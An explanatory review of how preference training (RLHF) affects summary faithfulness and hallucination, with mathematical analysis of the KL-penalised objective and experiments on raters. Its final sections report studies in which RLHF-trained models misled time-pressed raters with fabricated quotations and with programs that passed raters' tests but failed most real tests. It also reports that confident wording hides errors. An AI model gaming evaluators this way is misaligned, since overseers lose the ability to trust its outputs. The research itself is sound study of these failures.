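The RLHF model copied less from news articles than the base and supervised models did, so copying does not explain its higher ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found that 76% of the two-word sequences in the 6.7-billion-parameter base model's summaries also appeared in the article, compared with 57% for the supervised model and 51% for the RLHF model. Rewording the article more also gave the RLHF model more opportunities to make mistakes.

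The experiment gives less evidence about why RLHF outperformed supervised training. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly for their own posts, while the RLHF models also drew on thousands of hours of work by trained and closely monitored raters. In a fair comparison, people would have spent the same number of hours writing excellent summaries for the supervised models to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have cost too much. Some of the gain may therefore come from better human data rather than from RLHF itself.

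### InstructGPT and the value of a good prompt

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of requests that OpenAI's customers made. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3.

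Part of this margin reflects GPT-3's tendency to continue a prompt instead of answering it. To counter this, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix of worked examples, and the team kept the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with that prefix, compared with 85% without it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the distance between two models is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, which is $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$ without the prefix and $\ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90$ with it. By this measure, a single prefix used for every kind of task closed about half the gap.

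Both stages of training contributed to the rest of the gap. Raters preferred the instruction-tuned model to GPT-3 with the prefix, and the RLHF models to the instruction-tuned one. Adding pretraining text during RLHF made little difference to their preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues checked for two biases that might have favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so most were direct instructions, which suit a tuned model. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The raters might also have favoured a model trained on their own preferences, but a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

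The choice of instruction data also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix, and worse than the model tuned on the contractors' much smaller set of responses. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that classification and question answering, which academic datasets favour, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A preference for InstructGPT on this mixture is mainly evidence about helpfulness in writing tasks, and only indirect evidence about summaries.

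### Which stage reduced hallucination

On faithfulness, Ouyang and colleagues reported closed-domain hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. This comparison leaves out the instruction-tuned model in between, so it does not show how much of the reduction came from RLHF, although many later discussions attribute the reduction to it.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a January 2022 post about the same work, gives results for all three, combined across model sizes:

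| Measure | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Instruction tuning produced all of the improvement in hallucination, lowering the rate by 33.6 percentage points. RLHF then raised it by 9.4 points. The post's figure for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, but both are more than twice the instruction-tuned model's rate. Depending on which figure is right, RLHF reversed 28% or 39% of the earlier improvement.

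The instruction-tuned and RLHF models both try to do the task, so the increase in hallucination between them is harder to dismiss than the gap between GPT-3 and either one. Raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they compared outputs for training, so they may have rewarded extra detail. Longer outputs could also have raised the rate, because raters marked each output as a whole as hallucinated or not. The published rates cannot separate these explanations. They also come from a small part of the data, since summarisation made up 4.2% of customers' prompts and answering questions about a supplied text another 2.6%.

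TruthfulQA shows the opposite pattern. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and the model answers them without a source text. Instruction tuning left the score roughly unchanged, and RLHF almost doubled it. RLHF therefore improved factuality on this test while making closed-domain faithfulness worse in the same models, so a single figure for "truthfulness" would hide one of the changes. Some of the improvement also depends on what counts as an answer. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the largest RLHF model trained without added pretraining text gave true answers 88% of the time, but only 38% of its answers were both true and informative.

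InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some automatically scored reading tests. In SQuAD 2.0, a model answers questions about a passage or states that the passage lacks the answer, and it is scored on how many words its answer shares with a reference answer. DROP is a similar test whose questions require counting or arithmetic. The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 100.

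| Model | SQuAD 2.0, no examples | SQuAD 2.0, with examples | DROP, no examples | DROP, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 57.7 | 65.9 | 15.8 | 35.9 |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 43.7 | 52.0 | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| InstructGPT | 59.9 | 69.9 | 15.2 | 33.3 |

The test format may lower the tuned models' scores here. A complete, polite sentence shares a smaller proportion of its words with a two-word reference than a bare answer does, so a model can lose points without misreading the passage. When the prompt included examples of the expected format, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points on DROP. The model trained without pretraining text stayed far behind on both, so RLHF may have damaged more than its style of answering. Mixing pretraining text into the training repaired most of that loss.

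### News summaries with and without examples

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of tuning's advantage a few examples can give a base model. They asked models to summarize 100 CNN/DailyMail articles in three sentences each and 100 XSum articles in one sentence each. Models were given either just the instruction and the article (zero-shot) or five other articles with their reference summaries first (five-shot).

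Each cell in the table gives the zero-shot rating, then the five-shot rating. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the other two scales run from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred the sizes of the Instruct models from OpenAI's product names.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M | 0.29 → 0.86 | 1.92 → 3.73 | 1.84 → 3.85 | 0.26 → n/a | 2.03 → n/a | 1.90 → n/a |
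| GPT-3, 6.7B | 0.29 → 0.97 | 1.77 → 3.87 | 1.93 → 4.17 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 3.16 → 4.19 | 3.39 → 3.36 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 0.76 → 0.99 | 2.65 → 3.95 | 3.50 → 4.34 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 2.78 → 4.69 | 3.52 → 4.03 |
| Ada Instruct, 350M | 0.88 → 0.84 | 4.02 → 3.84 | 4.26 → 4.07 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 3.90 → 3.54 | 3.87 → 3.07 |
| Curie Instruct, 6.7B | 0.97 → 0.96 | 4.24 → 4.30 | 4.59 → 4.43 | 0.96 → 0.85 | 4.27 → 4.28 | 4.34 → 3.80 |
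| Davinci Instruct, 175B | 0.99 → 0.98 | 4.15 → 4.13 | 4.60 → 4.49 | 0.97 → 0.77 | 4.41 → 4.83 | 4.28 → 4.33 |

When neither was given examples, the smallest Instruct model beat the largest GPT-3 on all three CNN/DailyMail ratings, with 1/500 as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not scale, is the key to summarising without examples.

The five-shot results limit that conclusion. On CNN/DailyMail, examples raised the largest GPT-3's faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99, the same score the tuned model got without examples. At all three sizes, examples closed at least 97% of the zero-shot faithfulness gap between GPT-3 and the corresponding Instruct model, and 76% to 87% of the gaps in coherence and relevance. With examples, Cohere's base model also scored 0.99 for faithfulness, and Meta's OPT scored 0.96. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for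 a difference to appear, so they do not prove that the base and tuned models were equally faithful on harder material.

Examples had the opposite effect on XSum. With five examples, the largest GPT-3 became much more coherent, overtaking the tuned model's zero-shot score, but its faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The tuned model's faithfulness fell further, from 0.97 to 0.77. The examples probably caused both drops, because most of XSum's reference summaries are unfaithful to their articles. A model can learn the right length and style from such summaries, but it can also learn to add unsupported details. These results therefore don't show how faithful a base model would be with good examples, though the tuned model was more faithful when neither model was given any.

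When given no examples, the largest version of GPT-3 made two kinds of error in summarising an article about a Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. It failed to stick to the task, adding the question "What is the main idea of the article?" after a recognisable three-sentence summary. It also made a faithfulness error by calling the bag the most expensive in the world, which contradicts the article. The tuned model avoided both errors, but a zero-shot rating does not distinguish between the two kinds.

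### The training behind the "Instruct" models

Zhang and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper for their tuned OpenAI models, and readers often take the study's results as evidence for RLHF. However, the models OpenAI offered to customers differed from those in the InstructGPT paper. According to a footnote to OpenAI's 2022 post, the deployed versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method".

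*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post, drew attention to the difference by correcting its author's earlier assumption. The author had spent months discussing the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002, the product name of Davinci Instruct v2, as an effect of RLHF, and nobody had objected. According to a reply that summarised OpenAI's later documentation, the company had trained the model with FeedME, its name for supervised fine-tuning on responses written by people and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. OpenAI used RLHF with PPO for the next version, text-davinci-003, which is not in Zhang and colleagues' table.

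FeedME uses human judgements to choose training examples, but it does not reward the model for outputs that a reward model scores highly. The news results, including the tie with freelance writers, are therefore evidence about supervised training on selected examples. RLHF may still have influenced them indirectly. Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, FeedME would have passed on some of their behaviour.

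For the largest pair in the table, Zhang and colleagues compared text-davinci-002 with GPT-3, but OpenAI's documentation described text-davinci-002 as a tuned version of code-davinci-002, a newer base model. Some of the difference between the two could therefore also come from better pretraining. The pair with 6.7 billion parameters is a safer comparison, and it shows the same pattern on CNN/DailyMail. The base model scored 0.29 without examples and 0.97 with them, while the tuned model scored 0.97 without them.

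### How much of the gain comes from eliciting an existing ability

OpenAI interpreted InstructGPT's tuning as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompts alone. Its evidence was that the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach new abilities. This argument is suggestive at best, because a small amount of training may be too little to teach a model to read but enough to change how readily it adds details that the source lacks.

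The five-shot results are better evidence because examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters. GPT-3's faithfulness rose from 0.29 to 0.97 when it was shown five summaries, so it could already find the supported claims in a news article. It didn't simply get its accuracy from the examples, since raters found CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries less faithful than GPT-3's own. For short news articles, then, tuning improved faithfulness mostly by making the model attempt the task reliably. That is still a large benefit to users who supply no examples.

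Prompting the base model with examples recovers less of the gain from preference training. In Stiennon and colleagues' news test, the base model had examples in its prompt, and the RLHF model still scored 0.65 points higher on a seven-point scale. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the base model a prefix of examples, evaluators still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, although better examples for each task might have narrowed the gap further.

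Even this remaining gain may not be a new ability. Stiennon and colleagues also sampled many summaries from the supervised model, without training it further, and kept the one with the highest reward. When this method and RLHF reached the same average reward, raters judged their summaries similar in quality. Evidently the supervised model could already produce summaries as good as the RLHF model's, at least occasionally, and RLHF made it produce them routinely.

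Elicitation can also make a model less faithful. Davinci Instruct lost 20 points of faithfulness on XSum when its prompt included five poor examples. Its parameters had not changed, so it could still report a source accurately but did so less often. The increase in hallucination from the instruction-tuned model to InstructGPT may be a similar case, in which training favoured less careful answers from a model that could give more careful ones. Comparison with a base model cannot reveal such a change, because too much of the base model's score reflects failures to attempt the task. Comparing successive tuned checkpoints avoids this problem.

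## What mathematical analysis predicts

Researchers can study the effects of preference training mathematically, without comparing trained models. They start with the quantity that training maximises and derive what a model would write if training succeeded completely.

### The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective

For one prompt $x$, the penalised reward averaged over a model's outputs is

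$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To find the model that maximises it, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this in place of $r$ in the first equation leaves

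$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The model that maximizes $J$ therefore gives each output its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that it also covers RLVR, since only the source of the reward changes.

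Suppose the reference model writes only two summaries of the Norbeck article. It writes the plain, faithful summary A 70% of the time and summary B, which contains invented complaints from residents, 30% of the time. The reward model gives B a score 1 point higher than A. At $\beta = 1$, A's weight stays at 0.70 and B's becomes $0.30 \times e^{1} = 0.82$, so B's share is $0.82/1.52$, or 54%. The table gives the result for smaller values of $\beta$, and for a reference model that writes B only 1% of the time.

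| $\beta$ | B's weight is multiplied by | B's share, starting from 30% | B's share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 99.6% |

Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 may therefore be a much weaker penalty in one training run than in another.

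The solution describes only the target of training, and a real model may end up far from it. The derivation assumes that the reward stays fixed and that training can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, and PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the objective. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) distinguish between choosing a bad target and failing to reach the target. They also concede that the solution does not explain why average reward in actual RLHF runs rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

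### Small errors in the reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 point means that raters prefer the embellished summary 73% of the time. A weaker preference is enough to change the model's behaviour. If 60% of raters prefer B, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1, and the solution multiplies B's odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is a factor of 58, which raises B from 30% of outputs to 96%.

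The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the bias that could explain the InstructGPT results. In OpenAI's figures, closed-domain hallucination rose from 7.8% after instruction tuning to 17.2% after RLHF, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If hallucinating and faithful outputs each had a single score, a gap of 0.09 in favor of hallucinating outputs would produce this increase at $\beta = 0.1$. That gap is equivalent to raters preferring the hallucinating output 52% of the time. This doesn't show that raters had such a preference, but if they did, it could easily have gone unnoticed.

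Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false, but the theorem holds for any property that an output either has or lacks, including an unsupported claim. If a share $p$ of the reference model's outputs have the property, optimisation changes that share by

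$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over outputs with the property, and $m_0$ is the average over outputs without it. In the Norbeck example at $\beta = 1$, the change is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 / 1.52$, or 24 percentage points.

A reference model confident in the right answer is effectively safe from amplification only when optimisation is mild. Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor $p(1-p)$ that such a model is effectively safe, without adding this condition. In the last column of the table, the reference model embellishes 1% of the time. Optimisation raises that rate by less than 2 percentage points at $\beta = 1$, but to almost 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. Careful instruction tuning before RLHF may therefore delay the problem more than prevent it.

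Average scores can also mislead. Suppose every plain summary scores 0, nine in ten embellished ones score −1, and the tenth scores 2. Embellished summaries then score 0.7 points lower on average. If they start at 30% of outputs, their share falls to 26% at $\beta = 2$ but rises to 71% at $\beta = 0.5$, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few that score 2. Finding that a reward model gives invented detail lower scores on average is therefore not enough to predict what happens under strong optimisation.

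Sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their supervised model, amplifies errors in much the same way. If B always scores higher than A, this method returns A only when every sample is A. B's share is then $1 - 0.7^N$ for $N$ samples, which is 76% for four and 99.7% for sixteen. These figures are exact because the method involves no training that could fall short of its target, and they don't depend on the size of the reward gap.

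Preference training amplifies whatever the reward favours, so this analysis doesn't imply that it makes models less faithful. If the reward model scored B 1 point *lower*, B's share would fall from 30% to 14% at $\beta = 1$ and to about 0.002% at $\beta = 0.1$. The direction depends on the raters and the reward model, as does the point of over-optimisation, where true quality starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. Only experiments can establish either. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards favouring agreement were common, which is evidence about sycophancy but only a hint about summaries.

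### Variety among equally good outputs

Without a KL penalty, the model that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward is perfect. They acknowledge that someone who wants a summary may care only about the best one, but they argue that the spread of a model's outputs is a useful sign of its uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

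They and Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the same solution to argue that it often doesn't. "Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates on one output, or one type of output, when several would be good. Dividing the solution for one output by the solution for another removes $Z$ and gives

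$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, a slightly higher reward makes one exponentially more likely than the other. With a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the higher-reward output is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely.

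The effect can occur even when no output is noticeably better to a reader. For example, ten wordings of summary A might be equally faithful and readable, each with a 10% chance under the reference model. Suppose the reward model scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the differences are only noise. The top-scoring wording's share becomes 15% at $\beta = 1$, 63% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 0.01$. Here the model loses only variety of wording. If the ten summaries contained different facts from the article, the same noise would determine which facts readers see.

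*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any output that the reference model might produce keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, but the guarantee has little practical value when the penalty is weak, because a probability can be above zero and still be so small, such as $10^{-43}$, that no user will ever see the output.

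GX-Chen and colleagues identify another cause of collapse, which applies when several outputs receive the same reward, as is normal in RLVR. The reward term in the equation is then zero, so the outputs keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. For example, a program might give the same reward to every summary with exactly two sentences. If the reference model writes one such summary nine times as often as another, the ideal trained model will too.

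Calling this collapse is an overstatement. GX-Chen and colleagues count a solution as diverse only if *all* high-reward outputs have a high probability, so a model can fail their test just by being no more varied than its reference model. Unequal scores are a more important cause of the loss of variety in post-training. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also makes a milder claim than the title, that common settings "tend to" produce concentrated targets. With a strong enough penalty, the target can remain varied.

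Two outputs become equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals the penalty strength $\beta$ times the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. In the original Norbeck example, that happens at $\beta = 1/\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 1.18. The embellished summary is more likely than the plain one only when $\beta$ is below that value.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that when a model is flexible enough to match its target distribution, the variety of its outputs depends more on the target's shape than on the direction in which the KL divergence is measured. Such a model can match the target in either direction, so reversing the penalty does not guarantee variety. Many researchers have blamed the direction for the loss of variety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out their view that supervised training spreads a model's probability over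 everything in the target, while reinforcement learning can settle on one high-reward region. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds mainly for models too simple to match the target.

Their simplest experiment suggests that the target is not the whole explanation either. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The exact solution would have kept the base model's ratio of ones to twos, so it cannot explain the runs that ended on 2. The training process must have contributed, perhaps because later updates reinforced chance differences in early samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the course of training under idealised conditions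 and attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward itself, which the KL penalty only opposes.

In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues found little collapse when they trained a chat model on open-ended requests with two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct responses fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, and both changes were smaller than the standard error. Because the formula allows ratios of $10^{43}$, it can't predict how much variety a particular model will lose, so the loss has to be measured.

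GX-Chen and colleagues also propose raising the reward of good but rare outputs until every output above a chosen threshold is equally likely. This remedy increased variety in both experiments, but for summaries, any errors in the reward would carry over. If A and B both scored above the threshold, the ideal model would write the invented complaints half the time.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

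Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a reward can encourage false answers to factual questions even when the reward contains no error. They first prove that a base model whose probabilities are well calibrated (they match how often things are true) must make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could remove such errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading answers discourages this.

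Suppose someone asks in which month of 1931 the Mill Street bridge opened, but the article gives only the year. If a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a random guess has an expected score of 1/12, or about 0.08, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

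$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score for answering. Abstaining scores 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
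| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but their formula gives 3.) They propose putting the threshold in the test instructions so that a model can adjust to it. Partial credit for abstaining works the same way: if "I don't know" earns 0.25 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 25%.

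Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes how this kind of scoring made OpenAI's o4-mini appear more accurate than a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although o4-mini guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its average score would have been at most −0.5.

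The proof concerns the best way to take a test, but developers do not necessarily train on benchmarks. Its link to training is indirect when developers only use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. The link is direct in RLVR, where the reward is often the same right-or-wrong grade. Even there, the closed-form solution alone would not predict guessing, which improves the expected score only when the model cannot tell which answer is right. The solution treats each prompt separately, so it puts extra probability on the correct month as if the model could learn the answer to every question.

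The two analyses can be combined for a model that sees many questions like the one about the bridge and cannot distinguish those whose answer is May from those whose answer is June. Each guess then earns 1/12 of a point on average, and the solution multiplies the odds of guessing by $\exp(1/(12\beta))$. A model that initially abstained on half the questions would abstain on 30% of them at $\beta = 0.1$ and on about one in 4,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

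Preference training is different because a rater can prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions. Their argument is separate from the claim that instruction tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to invent facts.

The analysis applies even less directly to summaries, because the facts are in the source and a summary can leave out a doubtful detail. If a grader gives credit for detail without checking it, the incentive to guess returns, because a guess might earn credit that an omission would not. Kalai and colleagues note that their result still holds for models that search for documents when the search fails to settle the answer, so supplying a source does not remove the incentive in question answering either.

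Changing the reward seems to change the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR and found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This works better when a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy may respond to a penalty for wrong answers by abstaining on questions it would have got right and guessing on others.

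## Experiments on raters and reward models

Preference training can amplify small errors in the reward, so it matters which mistakes raters notice and what a reward model learns from their choices. Researchers have tested raters and reward models separately, and a few have also measured the effects on a trained model.

### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected two sets of ratings for the same 900 outputs to find out what an overall score measures. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. Four tuned models wrote most of them, and the rest were the datasets' reference texts.

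One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten types of error: harmful content, poor grammar, overstepping a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, false claims, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. Inconsistency with the request is close to unfaithfulness, because a request for a summary includes the article to be summarized. A second group, who never saw this list, scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

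Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the error marks. Each weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Refusal lowered the score most, while false claims and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four error types had no weight, but they were also the rarest, so there were too few cases to judge their effect. By these ratings, refusing to summarise the Norbeck article would lower a model's score more than getting the length of the closure wrong.

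Raters may not mind false claims much, but part of the explanation is probably that they don't notice them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for false claims, which take effort to check. Unreliable marks also shrink regression weights, so a false claim that a rater spots may lower the rating more than the regression implies. Whether raters overlook false claims or don't mind them makes little difference to training, because the model isn't penalized for errors that nobody notices.

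Hosking and colleagues also mixed in outputs that the same model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as containing more false claims and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request. A poor overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of accuracy. Studies that ask people to rate accuracy and overall quality separately, as Stiennon and colleagues did, may therefore get ratings that are less independent than they appear.

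### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They then checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed. The table shows the share of outputs marked with each error, excluding refusals.

| Version | False claims, by crowdworkers | False claims, by researchers | Inconsistency, by crowdworkers | Inconsistency, by researchers |
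|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three versions in the opposite order from the researchers on both types of error. The crowdworkers found false claims three times as often in the cautious outputs as in the assertive ones, while the researchers found them half as often in the cautious outputs as in the assertive ones.

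The crowdworkers' figures are more reliable because they cover 1,500 outputs. The researchers labeled only 300, spread over five versions (the other two varied the complexity of the language), or about 60 for each. The gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore a difference of roughly seven outputs. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that assertive wording makes errors harder to spot, but weaker evidence that assertive outputs contain more errors.

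Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Raters may reward a confident tone, or good answers may strike people as confident. The cautious versions got the lowest scores, which fits the first explanation, but they also differed from the other versions in length and content.

The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is preliminary, as Hosking and colleagues say. They found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The two models differ in size, base model and training data. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so the comparison lacks a model trained without human feedback.

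In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found only a weak relationship between the assertiveness of a GPT-4 model's explanations and an estimate of its internal certainty. The model was assessing political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged, and its explanations were often highly assertive when its certainty was low. This suggests that raters can't rely on a confident tone as a sign that a model is likely to be right. The model had already gone through post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage of training caused the mismatch.

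### Raters who lack the time to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF, which Hosking and colleagues could not do. It used a reading task and a programming task, both with known correct answers.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept only two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. For the programming task, a fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder 7B wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges with test cases.

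They then trained these models with PPO against rewards meant to resemble human approval. One reading model used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. Another used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Programs earned a reward if they passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

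Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know which model had written what, and they earned more for correct judgements. Each dataset contributed 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
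|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that raters' approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points; in relative terms, raters approved wrong outputs about 60% more often on both tasks. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, although the models' accuracy barely changed.

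Many of the arguments that convinced raters were unfaithful to the passage. The reading model invented evidence before and after RLHF, but before RLHF that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case after RLHF, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Programs became harder to read after RLHF, so raters relied more on their own tests. One program written after RLHF passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater rejected it.

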